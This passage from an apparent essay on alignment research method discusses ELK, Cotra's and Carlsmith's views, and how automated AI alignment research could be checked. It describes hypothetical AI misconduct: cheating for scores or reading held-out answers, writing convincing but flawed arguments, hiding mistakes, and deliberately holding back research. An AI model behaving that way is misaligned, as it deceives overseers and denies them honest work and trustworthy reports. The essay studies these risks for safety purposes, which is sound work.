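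Experiments alone don't correct every mistake, however. Park and colleagues' method for eliciting knowledge took the correct answer as an input, and no number of extra test questions would have exposed this. An experiment's feedback is only as reliable as its controls, and to choose them a researcher has to look for alternative explanations, as the breaker does.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* with Christiano and Xu, is more enthusiastic about experiments. In 2022 she said she expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to be empirical, measured by either hours or credit. She was quite sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen. The main exception was ARC's, though she said she had a "massive conflict of interest" because she is married to its founder. She said she would feel fairly sympathetic to people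 who were as sceptical of ARC's work as she was of other theoretical research.

Conceptual work can still matter on her view. She thought there was much less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many of the people doing it understood the problem differently and so worked on less central difficulties. She also distinguished between describing a problem and trying to solve it. She valued the early arguments that AI might be dangerous far more than the mathematical theories of agency that followed, though she expected even those arguments' share of the eventual credit to be fairly small, just as a founder's stake in a company shrinks as the company grows.

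ELK's distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator describes a problem and has helped experimenters decide what to test. Its long series of regularizers is an attempt at a solution, and Cotra's general scepticism applies more to that part.

One participant in the discussion disagreed with her, replying that five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment. Another comment defended experiments whose papers seem dull, because their main value may be the tools and practical skill that a laboratory builds up for later. By that standard, a first test of the time penalty on French sentences could be useful even if nobody learned much about ELK from it. But the standard is easy to meet, because almost any experiment builds some skill.

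### Which half could an AI take over?

Carlsmith thinks disaster is likely if AI systems start to do most of the work of making AI more capable while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few, unless developers slow down. He therefore wants AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Developers have to be able to recognise good alignment research so that they can train the AI on their judgments or change the setup until the work improves. If they can't, the AI may appeal to reviewers' biases, cheat to get a good score, or produce work that reviewers don't know how to judge.

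The laboratory version of the time penalty suits this kind of automation fairly well. Developers could give the French testbed to a team of AI agents and ask them to increase the share of honest reporters. Each attempt would get a score, and people could inspect the code behind the best ones.

Even a measurable score can be misleading. Suppose the agents try 200 methods, none of which has any effect, and half of all reporters are honest anyway. If they train 100 reporters per method, each result has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the best of the 200 will look about 14 points better than it is. The experimenters would need a second testbed that the agents had never seen, and would have to make sure that the agents hadn't found a way to read the held-out answers.

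In the paper version, the agents have no such number. An AI could write an argument that the penalty works, but people would have to judge whether it was right. Training the AI on their judgments would reward any argument that convinces them, which may include flawed arguments whose errors they can't find. The choice between producing sound arguments and producing convincing ones resembles the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, so developers who try to automate the search for a solution to ELK could run into ELK itself.

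Reviewers have a similar problem with human work, but they usually know more about its author. Carlsmith points out that people often have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good research. A review that catches honest mistakes may then be enough, even if it wouldn't catch a mistake the author was trying to hide. That evidence is harder to get for an AI. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't obvious whose judgment the AI should learn from.

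The same difficulties affect AI research in general, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. Carlsmith takes only some comfort from this. Developers can try again after a flawed idea ruins a training run, but they may not get another chance if the flaw is in an argument that a powerful system is safe.

He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve people's ability to judge the rest. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people. The builder-breaker game would provide good material. Christiano once had to repair a story in which a computer simulates a world that includes the computer itself, which is the kind of error a reviewer ought to find. Researchers could also train AI systems on easy problems and test them on harder ones that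 people can still check, to learn how the systems might behave on problems that people can't check.

These experiments would be worth running, but they have the same limit as the French testbed. Researchers can plant only mistakes they know how to make, and can grade only problems that somebody can solve. An AI deliberately working against them could also do well on the planted mistakes while hiding others, or hold back its best research. Carlsmith recognises this danger and thinks detecting or preventing such behaviour would have to be a large part of the work.

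He sees some reasons for optimism about conceptual research. He finds current AI systems decent at philosophy, and conceptual work doesn't require waiting for experiments to finish. He is also cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances that no experiment can test, just as developers could build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves.

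Christiano and colleagues put more weight on preparation. If finding a better approach to alignment will be one of the most important jobs for AI systems, they think people should do more of that job in advance. This would help show whether a solution is feasible, and it would better prepare people to hand the work over to AI systems that have uneven abilities and need close supervision. The two positions are compatible. If AI help will be hardest to check in conceptual research, human researchers have a reason to spend some of their time on it now, even if they expect AI systems to run most of the experiments.
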